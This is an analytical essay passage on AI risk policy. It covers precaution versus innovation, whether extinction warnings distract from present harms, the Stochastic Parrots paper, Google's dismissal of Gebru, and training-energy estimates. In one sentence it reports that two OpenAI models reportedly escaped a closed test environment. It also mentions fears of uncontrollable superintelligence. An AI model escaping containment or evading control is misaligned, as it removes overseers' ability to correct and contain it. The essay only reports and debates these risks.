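If people can make H as large as they like, Price's rule has the same problem as Manson's catastrophe principle. One person can demand a ban on AI because it might destroy humanity, while another can demand that companies build it faster because it might prevent a plague that would destroy humanity.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a more practical version of this objection in *'We simply do not know'*. He imagines a society that faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 lesser hazards, some extremely bad and 90% likely. It can eliminate any of them, but at a high cost. If it always tries to avoid the worst case, it may spend everything on preventing one possible catastrophe and have nothing left for disasters that are very likely to happen.

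Defenders of precaution can reply by requiring a minimum standard of evidence, however large H becomes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein discusses, would use the maximin rule only when the threat is credible, nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people would care little about what they gave up to avoid it. Courts have set minimum standards too. The seabed chamber looked for "plausible indications of potential risks", and European judges do not let regulators act on a purely hypothetical risk. Under such a standard, a larger H still lowers the probability needed for action, but there must be some evidence that the threat is real.

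In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) warn against both missing a real existential risk and imagining one that doesn't exist. They tentatively class runaway AI as unlikely but very severe, and point out that a company can recognise such a risk and still choose to tolerate it for now.

Gardiner's requirement that people give up little is hard to meet for AI. Sunstein thinks eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. John McGinnis, a legal scholar whom Druzin and colleagues criticise, would rather postpone regulating existential risk until regulators know more. His advice is sound only if a clear warning comes while people can still act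 on it.

### The case against precaution as a default

Sunstein is better known for an earlier attack on precaution, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He accepts weak versions of the principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, but objects to strong versions, which call for regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that such a rule forbids every course of action, including inaction, because each creates some risk.

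Testing new medicines for longer protects people from bad drugs but keeps good drugs from patients who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. When the Clinton administration proposed a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, estimates of the lives it would save ranged from about five to more than 100 a year. But the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency later worried that the cost of removing arsenic would close local water companies and leave people to dig wells with even more arsenic.

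Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and ignore others. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. With AI, a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic system may well complain, but no list of documented harms will ever include a patient who would have lived if a good system had arrived a year earlier.

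This is a powerful objection to a rule that covers every conceivable harm. It has less force against a rule that covers only irreversible catastrophe and requires a minimum level of evidence, because the dangers of delaying a technology and of proceeding with it are then often unequal. Delaying a medical system could lead to many deaths without threatening civilisation. Sunstein defends some caution about unlikely disasters. He observes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's expected loss is slightly smaller, at $19.80. He also suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, while stronger evidence could justify making companies disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence could justify controls.

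The think tanks that oppose precaution for AI go further. In ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin recommend an "innovation principle" instead. They argue that most innovations do much more good than harm and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage new technology and rely on markets, liability suits and existing laws, adding targeted rules only where these will not suffice and the potential harm is more than minor. ITIF promotes innovation policy, and its conclusion suits companies that would otherwise have to seek approval for their products. Kaivanto notes in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) that interest groups support both principles.

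Castro and McLaughlin opposed bans on facial recognition, government approval of algorithms before use, and the AI Now Institute's demand that core public agencies stop using "black box" systems. They pointed out that a system that keeps learning might need repeated approval, and argued that explainable systems are often less accurate. Researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had trained a system called Deep Patient on the records of 700,000 patients. It predicted some diseases very well, but its developers could not easily tell why it made a particular prediction. A hospital can still check such a system's predictions by seeing which patients fall ill.

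Castro and McLaughlin accepted precaution for nuclear power, because a mistake could be catastrophic, but they did not think AI belonged in the same class. They quoted a researcher who said there was "no chance" of a takeover by machines. Their disagreement with Price is therefore mostly about probability. Ruling out a takeover was hard to justify in 2019, and it looks even harder to justify now that many leading AI researchers have signed the extinction statement.

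The case against special precaution is stronger for ordinary harms, as long as the injured person can find out what happened and get a remedy. A job applicant rejected by a hidden algorithm may be unable to do either.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, makes a narrower argument about large language models in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024). It argues that current AI regulation, including the European Union's AI Act, rests on precautionary methods designed for older systems that analyse large datasets. Language models work differently, so AEI would regulate specific applications case by case instead of writing overarching rules. A health regulator could then examine a chatbot that gives medical advice without judging the same model's use in writing advertisements. But if a model can help someone make a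 weapon, the danger exists whatever application its developer intended. Sætra and Danaher make a similar complaint about the AI Act, which already sorts systems largely by where people use them.

### Where each side agrees with the harm-focused critics

Like the critics, catastrophe-focused advocates want to restrain companies early. Druzin and colleagues want developers to understand a system's dangers before they sell it, much as Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC want companies to prove that a system is not harmful. Brauner and Chan call for independent audits, and the three groups' programme includes a similar demand.

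Like the critics, the opponents of precaution prefer to rely on existing law and pay attention to specific uses. ITIF, like Gebru, wants those who cause harm to be held responsible under existing law. It even accepts that explanations can help make AI accountable in criminal justice, where competition does less to improve quality. But AI Now and its allies wanted to prohibit five of the specific uses they considered, whereas Castro and McLaughlin regarded bans as the most extreme form of precaution.

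## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

Harm-focused critics also object that warnings of catastrophe distract people from the harm AI is already doing, an objection that has little to do with how likely a catastrophe is. The *Nature* editorial that Price answered called on readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote Stochastic Parrots), said much the same to El País in 2024.

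The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms can mean several things. People who read about extinction may worry less about biased hiring tools. Funders and legislatures may give catastrophe the money and time they would have given to present harms. Companies may promote fears of catastrophe to avoid answering for what their products do. Any of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

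### What the public worries about

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

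Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely that outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines affected these ratings. The P values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, and some would look significant by chance.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
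| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
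| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but mostly did not make them take immediate harms less seriously. In February, they made people take those harms more seriously. The exception is May's fall of 0.42 points, which only just misses the usual 5% cut-off for significance. The June experiment was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category, so its estimate is probably more reliable. Its P value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as May's unlikely among Americans. The effect in Britain is less certain, because half of May's participants were British and none of June's were.

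In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Five headlines are far less exposure than months of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi's control group also read nothing, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about a faulty benefits system. Readers are unlikely to worry about a harm they never hear of, and a comparison with people who read nothing cannot detect that effect.

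The harms that worry people most are also not necessarily the ones that move them to act. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, reported a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults that tested which of 11 arguments about AI's harms made people willing to act. Environmental damage came first, job losses ranked much lower, and extinction came last, according to the lab's account in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. Anger was more strongly associated with action than fear or anxiety. AI-enabled warfare, rather than environmental damage, caused the most concern, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates*.

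Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 1,063 respondents. Jobs and children moved people most and existential risk least. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to their own lives. The two trials had different results for jobs but similar results for extinction.

The lab has a possible conflict of interest. The environment came top in its results, and its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, which has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. But the lab's earlier funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, was written mainly to help AI safety campaigners, and the result must have disappointed many of them. The proposal also warned that messages that work in a controlled setting might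 not work in a real campaign.

These trials compared arguments with one another. They suggest that a campaign group that can print only one leaflet will get less action from a leaflet about extinction than from one about another harm, but they do not show that hearing about extinction makes anyone less willing to act on other harms.

Survey experiments cannot show what institutions do. Voters may care about both biased algorithms and runaway AI, but a parliamentary committee may have time for only one bill. A foundation may follow its largest donor and ignore public opinion.

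### Money and legislative time

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on nonprofits and other work to make AI safe. Critics can fairly call this a lot of money, but the total does not show that work on present harms lost funding. Suppose donors give $10 million a year to research on discrimination by algorithms, and new donors then give $50 million a year to research on catastrophe. The share for discrimination research falls from 100% to 17%, but its researchers have as much money as before. They have lost funding only if some of the $50 million would otherwise have gone to them.

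Longtermism gives a reason to expect that some talk of catastrophe would draw attention from present harms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) gives the example of a longtermist who would rank lowering the probability of extinction above building a hospital now. A donor with a fixed budget who accepts this ranking will knowingly take money from present needs. The example doesn't show how many donors have done so with money meant for AI's present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 review which found that AI ethics organisations were still receiving funding and that public interest in the subject had grown or held steady. The review measured interest partly by Google searches, which are weak evidence about budgets.

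The record is better for legislatures. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2025 California passed a law on catastrophic risk, SB 53, but in the same session it also passed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. In 2026, when warnings of extinction were widely reported, Seattle adopted a moratorium on data centres and the New York State Assembly passed a statewide one.

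The critics' best example is probably the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, just as climate summits prioritise warming over local air pollution. This is only partly convincing, because disinformation and surveillance technology cross borders too. The House of Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords committee accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

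None of this settles whether concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms. The release of ChatGPT made people more worried about both, so laws on both could multiply even if each took time from the other. California might have passed a stricter chatbot law if nobody had mentioned catastrophe, or it might have passed none. To find out, a researcher would need to compare similar legislatures, only some of which had a sudden burst of talk about catastrophe for unrelated reasons, or find records of a committee choosing between bills on the two concerns. Swoboda and colleagues reasonably conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but this does not show that displacement doesn't happen.

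### Who gains from the warnings

Some critics question AI companies' motives for talking about catastrophe. At a human rights conference in June 2023, Gebru called talk of existential risk a diversion by the same people who had put large sums into AI companies, and she made a similar charge in her 2026 interviews. Philip Ball made the charge at greater length in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

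Ball was dismayed that journalists hardly questioned where such claims came from and assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. In his view, technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and the product's danger serves to confirm their genius. He therefore thinks critics should challenge the framing rather than the probabilities. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* compares this with the alarm about disinformation on Facebook, because if Facebook's advertisements could swing an election, they could presumably also sell shoes.

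Ball is right that building a model does not make someone an authority on its effects on society. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* also describes a survey in which only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. But a researcher can worry more about misinformation and still take existential risk seriously. In another survey, which Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. A regulator needs some view of how likely such an outcome is, even if the framing may be misleading.

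Ball's own history makes it hard to see the story as "imposed by the AI industry itself". He mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI. Academics, politicians and people from civil society signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside company heads. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google that year to speak more freely about the danger.

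Some of the warnings are also poor advertising. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. By then, two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. In 2024, whistleblowers had complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to keep staff from telling regulators about safety risks. If it did, it was probably not trying to cause as much alarm as possible, though it may have been trying to control the alarm.

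Critics also disagree about what the companies want. Gebru thinks they talk about catastrophe to escape regulation. The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, thinks big companies want regulation because it would stop others from giving away competing models. A company could want both, for instance if it supported a licence that only large firms could afford but opposed liability for its own errors. But if critics treat both support for a law and opposition to it as signs of bad faith, nothing a company does could clear it of that charge.

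Swoboda and colleagues point out that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. The evidence fits a more limited charge than Ball's, that some companies profit from a fear of catastrophe they did not invent and do not control. Their executives can be sincere and still profit, and Ball himself thinks they have come to believe their own myth. The duties a company accepts are easier to check than its executives' beliefs. The voluntary standards that executives signed at the White House in September 2026 bound them to very little.

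### What displacement would add to the cost of precaution

If a precaution against catastrophe takes staff or time away from present harms, the resulting loss is part of its cost. Call this loss D. The decision threshold then becomes

p* = (C + D)/H

With C = 1 and H = 100, the threshold is 1% if precaution displaces nothing. If regulators neglect present harms and people lose 4 as a result, D is 4 and the threshold rises to 5%. If an audit for dangerous capabilities also uncovers discrimination and prevents a loss of 0.5, D is -0.5 and the threshold falls to 0.5%. The same calculation applies to work on present harms, which could take experts away from preventing a catastrophe.

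*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues in general terms that D is small, while accepting that displacement sometimes happens. Campaigners have begun to act as though it is. In February 2026 PauseAI, which campaigns mainly on extinction, and Pull the Plug, which campaigns on existing harms, marched together past OpenAI's London offices. *One year of PauseAI UK* put attendance at about 300, split equally between the two groups. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that the organisers also had support from Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests against data centres the same weekend. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* pointed out that climate campaigners had similarly connected traffic pollution with global warming.

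Ng objects to groups that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. If campaigners who care mostly about extinction ally with residents near a data centre and talk about water use because it polls better, the campaigners may lose interest once the water problem is solved.

How much talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms depends on what is scarce. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that public concern can grow, but trained evaluators and committee time are harder to increase quickly. Some remedies also help with only one kind of harm. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which may do a lot to reduce discrimination but little to prevent extinction.

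If a precaution against catastrophe would divert a lot of attention and resources from present harms, that is a reason to look for one that diverts less or is more widely useful. It has no bearing on how probable the catastrophe is. If a licensing scheme for the most powerful models would occupy a regulator's entire staff, critics have a good argument against that scheme, but the government could answer it by hiring more people.

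## The 2020–2021 case against ever-larger language models

Two years before the pause letter, some of its later critics had themselves asked AI researchers to hold back. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next or fill a gap. BERT, a Google model from 2019, had 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. By early 2021, Google's Switch-C had 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 4,000 times as many, and learned from 745 gigabytes.

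Bender and colleagues used earlier findings, not new experiments, to argue for planning before building. Their argument does not depend on a catastrophe occurring.

### From cost to caution

Larger models generally cost more to train. In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues had estimated that designing and training a translation model by one method emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. They also estimated that gaining 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for translations, cost $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues added that such prices keep poorer research groups out, and that the people climate change hurts first rarely benefit from the models.

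The training text also becomes harder to examine as it grows, and a bigger collection is not necessarily more representative. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men. It then filtered the data for GPT-3 by looking for text similar to GPT-2's training text. Another large dataset leaves out every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual. This removes some pornography, but also pages that gay and transgender people wrote for one another.

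Bender and colleagues used the term "documentation debt" for the result of collecting more text than anyone can describe. Auditing the finished model does not fully solve the problem, because auditors have to know in advance which groups the model might treat badly, and the software they use to score text for toxicity makes mistakes.

Readers then find more meaning in the model's output than it has, because people understand a message partly by working out what its writer meant, even when it has no writer. Bender and colleagues described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), a system that stitches together sequences of words according to probability, without reference to meaning. Their best-known example is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". The translation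 was fluent, so the police had no sign from the text that it was wrong.

Work on large models was taking researchers away from other approaches. About 26% of the papers Bender and colleagues sampled from language-technology conferences since 2018 cited BERT. Yet other researchers had found that models passed some tests of understanding by picking up accidental cues in the questions. Bender and colleagues thought some of this effort would be better spent on smaller, carefully chosen datasets and on languages that lack huge amounts of online text. They wanted researchers to consider these concerns before starting a project, because people already committed to one are less likely to change course when they see evidence of harm.

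Some of these harms were on record, including the arrest and the biases in existing models. But Bender and colleagues were forecasting how much harm even larger models would do, based on known mechanisms and the behaviour of smaller models, which makes their argument precautionary. Margaret Mitchell, in UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021), said that immediate action was needed because "it's already becoming too late". Catastrophe-focused advocates reason the same way about timing. The argument also required less evidence than Gebru in 2026 required of claims about catastrophe. Stochastic Parrots relied on published studies, but none of them could have measured the effects of models that did not yet exist.

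### Planning before building

Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to weigh a model's environmental impact and financial cost first, and to judge models by their efficiency as well as their accuracy. They also wanted every project to budget for documentation and to collect only as much text as it could afford to document. If documentation cost $1,000 per gigabyte, a team with $100,000 to spend on it would stop at 100 gigabytes, even if it could download more for free. Because the limit depends on the budget, this rule restrains a university more than a rich company.

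"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also recommended the pre-mortem, in which a team assumes that its project has failed and works back to the causes. A team planning a chatbot for tenants, for example, might imagine having to withdraw it after a year. One member suggests that it gave people an outdated deadline for contesting an eviction, and another that it misunderstood tenants writing in a second language. The team can then change the plan or drop it. Under a related approach, value sensitive design, the team would consult both the tenants and people who never use the chatbot but could suffer from its mistakes, such as the tenants' families.

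The strictest demand concerns systems that imitate people. Bender and colleagues called work on such systems "a bright line in ethical AI development" and said developers need to understand and model the effects on society first, so that they can block foreseeable harm. This condition puts the burden of proof on developers. It is not an outright ban, which is what "bright line" usually means and what Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC later sought for certain practices. Bender and colleagues addressed their appeal mainly to researchers and did not propose a law to enforce it.

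Gebru soon concluded that appeals were not enough. In 2022 she told The Markup that a company that could release a product in a month would not spend three years on it just because a paper recommended it. She wanted a law requiring companies to prove they had carried out impact assessments. "I want to slow them down," she said, though the DAIR statement the following year was milder.

Bender and colleagues considered whether their own precaution, to stop building larger language models, could harm Deaf and hard of hearing people. Advances in language models had improved speech recognition, which can provide captions. Bender and colleagues replied that researchers could improve speech recognition in other ways, and that the largest models were usually too slow for live captions. They added that if large models proved essential, developers could keep them for captioning and limit the harm from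 other uses, perhaps by putting a detectable watermark in generated text.

They deserve credit for looking for someone their proposal might hurt. But they chose a case in which the largest models had little to offer at the time. They did not estimate what anyone else would lose, so they examined only a small part of C in the decision threshold p* = C/H.

### Google's response

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team when they worked on the paper, and both had left the company by the time it appeared. Simonite (2021) reported in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Google executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru in November 2020 to retract the paper or remove her name and those of several team members. Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google revealed who had reviewed the paper and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would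 leave after a transition period. She also emailed a list for women at Google's AI lab, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing parts of that email. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said the paper fell below the company's standard because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported that the draft did mention several such efforts, but argued that they were not enough. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, who had used a script to search her work email for notes on alleged discrimination. The company accused her of taking confidential documents, and her lawyers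 said it had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

Simonite could not establish who decided to block the paper, or why. Google's behaviour shows a problem with waiting for better evidence, since a company can control what its own researchers publish about its products, but it does not make the paper's arguments correct. Gebru told The Markup that managers discourage staff from looking for problems because they would then have to fix them. Arcuri's argument for making firms demonstrate safety depends on the same incentive.

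### The energy figures

Dean also co-wrote a detailed reply on energy, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021). It showed that the estimate of 284 tonnes was too high. Strubell's group had assumed that Google trained full-size models while searching for a better design, but Google's engineers had searched with small models and scaled up only the best designs. The estimate was therefore 18.7 times too high for an average organisation, and 88 times too high for Google's efficient data centres, where the search emitted 3.2 tonnes. Developers can also reuse the resulting design in many models without repeating the search.

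The correction came mostly from Google researchers, who had an interest in a low figure but also had records that outsiders lacked. They acknowledged that the use of small models was hard to spot from outside, and recommended that developers publish their energy use, a remedy Bender and colleagues had already supported.

Patterson and colleagues also calculated what it took to train five large language models:

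| Model | Parameters (billions) | Energy (MWh) | Net emissions (tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 2.6 | 232 | 96 |
| T5 | 11 | 86 | 47 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 1,287 | 552 |
| GShard-600B | 619 | 24 | 4.3 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,500 | 179 | 59 |

Training GPT-3 emitted almost twice as much carbon as the discredited estimate for the design search. GShard and the Switch Transformer have more parameters than GPT-3 but needed far less energy to train, because they activate only a tiny part of the model for each piece of text.

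Google researchers Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that total training emissions would fall if the whole field adopted the best practices. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, found exponential growth instead. They estimated that training GPT-4 took 32.8 GWh, about 25 times as much energy as GPT-3. They suspect a rebound effect, in which savings from better chips and methods encourage developers to train even larger models. Their data cannot prove this, and they could make estimates for only about a quarter of the models in the database they used. Still, Bender and colleagues were right that the environmental impact of training was rising, even though their most striking figure was wrong.

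People also use energy every time they run a model. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) reports that the energy needed for a response rises steeply with model size. For longer tasks, a small model's mistakes can cancel its advantage. Suppose a task has n steps, each step takes energy e, and the model gets each step right with probability r. If one mistake ruins the task, and the model always runs to the end, the average energy per successful task is

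n × e / rⁿ

A small model that uses 1 unit of energy per step and gets 95% of steps right uses less energy per successful task on short tasks than a large one that uses 5 units and gets 99% right. Beyond about 39 steps, the large model uses less. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) found the same pattern in real models. On tasks with software tools, a model with 1 billion parameters was the most efficient up to 4 steps, but one with 27 billion was the most efficient beyond about 50 to 60. This supports the advice to compare energy use before choosing a model, but not a general preference for small ones.

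### Is size the problem?

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg agreed with most of the paper but thought it was wrong to focus on model size. Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that a small model can also waste energy, learn from bad data and produce racist text. If people blame size, they may wrongly conclude that small models are safe.

He was right about that danger, but he went too far in claiming that none of the paper's concerns was about model size. Bender and colleagues cited a study in which larger models were more likely to reveal personal information from their training data. The size of the dataset matters too. BERT's training data contained 3.3 billion words and GPT-3's almost half a trillion, according to Simonite. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 110 years to read BERT's and roughly 16,000 years to read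 GPT-3's. A team can describe a large dataset by sampling it, but a sample may miss rare material, such as one person's medical records.

Goldberg also objected that the paper was politically one-sided. A model that has never seen a slur cannot detect one, and a historian may want a model that reflects the prejudices of old texts. Some readers replied that Bender and colleagues were describing the risks of certain outputs, not saying what every model should contain. That reading fits the paper's complaint about the list of banned words.

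The philosopher Michael Lissack was harsher. In *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), he said the draft presented advocacy as research because it listed harms without weighing them against benefits. He had also publicly supported Gebru's departure from Google, but his objection still deserves an answer. The published paper asks researchers to consider whether benefits outweigh risks, yet it discusses hardly any benefits besides speech recognition, which is a serious gap in an argument for restraint. Lissack also asked who would be wise enough to choose the training text. Bender and colleagues recommended involving the people a system affects, but did not explain how to settle disagreements among them.

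### What later models do to the argument

Bender and colleagues held that language models do not understand language. Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a model trained only on text has access only to the forms. They imagined an octopus that listens in on messages between two people on separate islands. It learns to imitate their replies, but when one of them asks how to build a coconut catapult, it cannot give useful instructions. The blogger segyges replies in *polly wants a better argument* that some models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult.

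By late 2026, successors of these models had proved famous open conjectures. In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". Chance cannot explain a long proof, because even a process that got each step right 99% of the time would complete a 1,000-step proof without a mistake only about once in 23,000 attempts. A generous reader cannot supply the missing meaning either, because an invalid step makes a proof invalid however fluent it sounds.

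A defender of the paper could answer that mathematicians can check a formal proof by its form alone, so a system might produce one without understanding it. Newer systems also do more than predict text. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Mitchell now distinguishes language models from "AI systems", which she does not count as stochastic parrots. Gebru still applied the phrase to current systems in 2026.

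In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how models handle meaning by giving several of them descriptions of invented languages with features that are rare or unknown in real ones. The models could not rely on familiar patterns, yet their answers moved in the direction the descriptions implied, and some matched complex translations exactly. Performance varied between models, and what sounded plausible still strongly influenced their answers. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) places language models somewhere between a purely statistical process and human reasoning. Philosophers dispute whether any of this is understanding, but models have done work that once required expert mathematicians.

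This damages the paper's case for moving research elsewhere more than it damages the paper's other arguments. Bender and colleagues doubted that large models were bringing researchers closer to machines that understand language, and hoped that smaller datasets would work better. They had no evidence that smaller datasets could lead to comparable abilities. Their point about neglected languages still holds, since a model can prove theorems in English and be of little use to someone who speaks only Dhivehi.

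The arguments about energy and documentation do not depend on whether models understand anything. A very capable model still uses electricity, and its developers may still not know what is in its training data. But the models' abilities affect whether these problems justify holding them back. If large models can do valuable work that smaller ones cannot, holding them back loses more, which raises C and the decision threshold. More capable models can also do more damage when misused, which raises H and lowers the threshold. Bender and colleagues offered no way to tell which effect is larger.

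Misleading text is a problem whether or not the model understands it, because the harm comes from people trusting a false statement that nobody answers for. Better models make fewer mistakes, but people may also check them less. Suppose an early model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and wary readers catch 190 of them. A later model gets only 5 wrong, but readers have stopped checking and catch none. Total errors have fallen by a factor of 40, but uncaught errors have only halved, from 10 to 5.

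The condition on imitating people has become more important as models have become better at it. Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, defends "stochastic parrot" as a name for the mistake of inferring intelligence from fluency. That warning still holds where fluency is the only evidence, but a proof is a different kind of evidence. The phrase may even have begun to undermine the restraint it was meant to encourage. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) warns that people who picture these models as parrots may see less need to regulate them.

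## What the critics predicted before it happened

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* contained predictions as well as advice. In her retrospective essay *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender (2026) wrote that she and her colleagues drafted the paper two years before ChatGPT, when people mostly weren't using language models to produce text. She added that the foreseeable harms of imitating people had since occurred. That is hard to check because the paper did not list those harms. Its other predictions were more specific, and in December 2021 researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published a longer set. Enough time has passed to compare both sets with what happened.

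### Observed and anticipated risks

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks. Most of them worked for a company that built such models, so they were not critics in Gebru's position, but they repeatedly cited Stochastic Parrots. They left out any risk that depended on abilities several years away, including superintelligence.

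They labelled each of the 21 risks "observed" or "anticipated". Observed risks were well documented and needed a remedy, while anticipated risks needed more analysis to establish how likely they were. Ten were anticipated, including scams, malicious code, surveillance and excessive trust in human-like chatbots.

*Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a shorter version of the 2021 report, defined anticipated risks as ones not yet seen in language models but likely enough to merit attention. It moved disinformation from anticipated to observed, and unequal access to the technology's benefits from observed to anticipated. The evidence for moving disinformation was thin. The main examples were a student who had used GPT-3 to write a popular fake blog post and a study in which people could not tell machine-written news from human-written news. Both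 had been in the 2021 report, and neither involved a real disinformation campaign.

"Observed" could mean only that a model was able to do something harmful. A documented harm also requires that someone used the model that way and that someone suffered as a result. Several of the predictions below came true only in the first sense.

### Eight predictions and their outcomes

| Prediction | Proposed mechanism | Evidence at the time | Record by 2026 |
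|---|---|---|---|
| Biased output | Models learn stereotypes from their training text | GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases | Correct, though the bias is often less open |
| Leaks of private data | Models memorise some of their training text | At least 0.1% of GPT-2 samples were verbatim copies | Correct |
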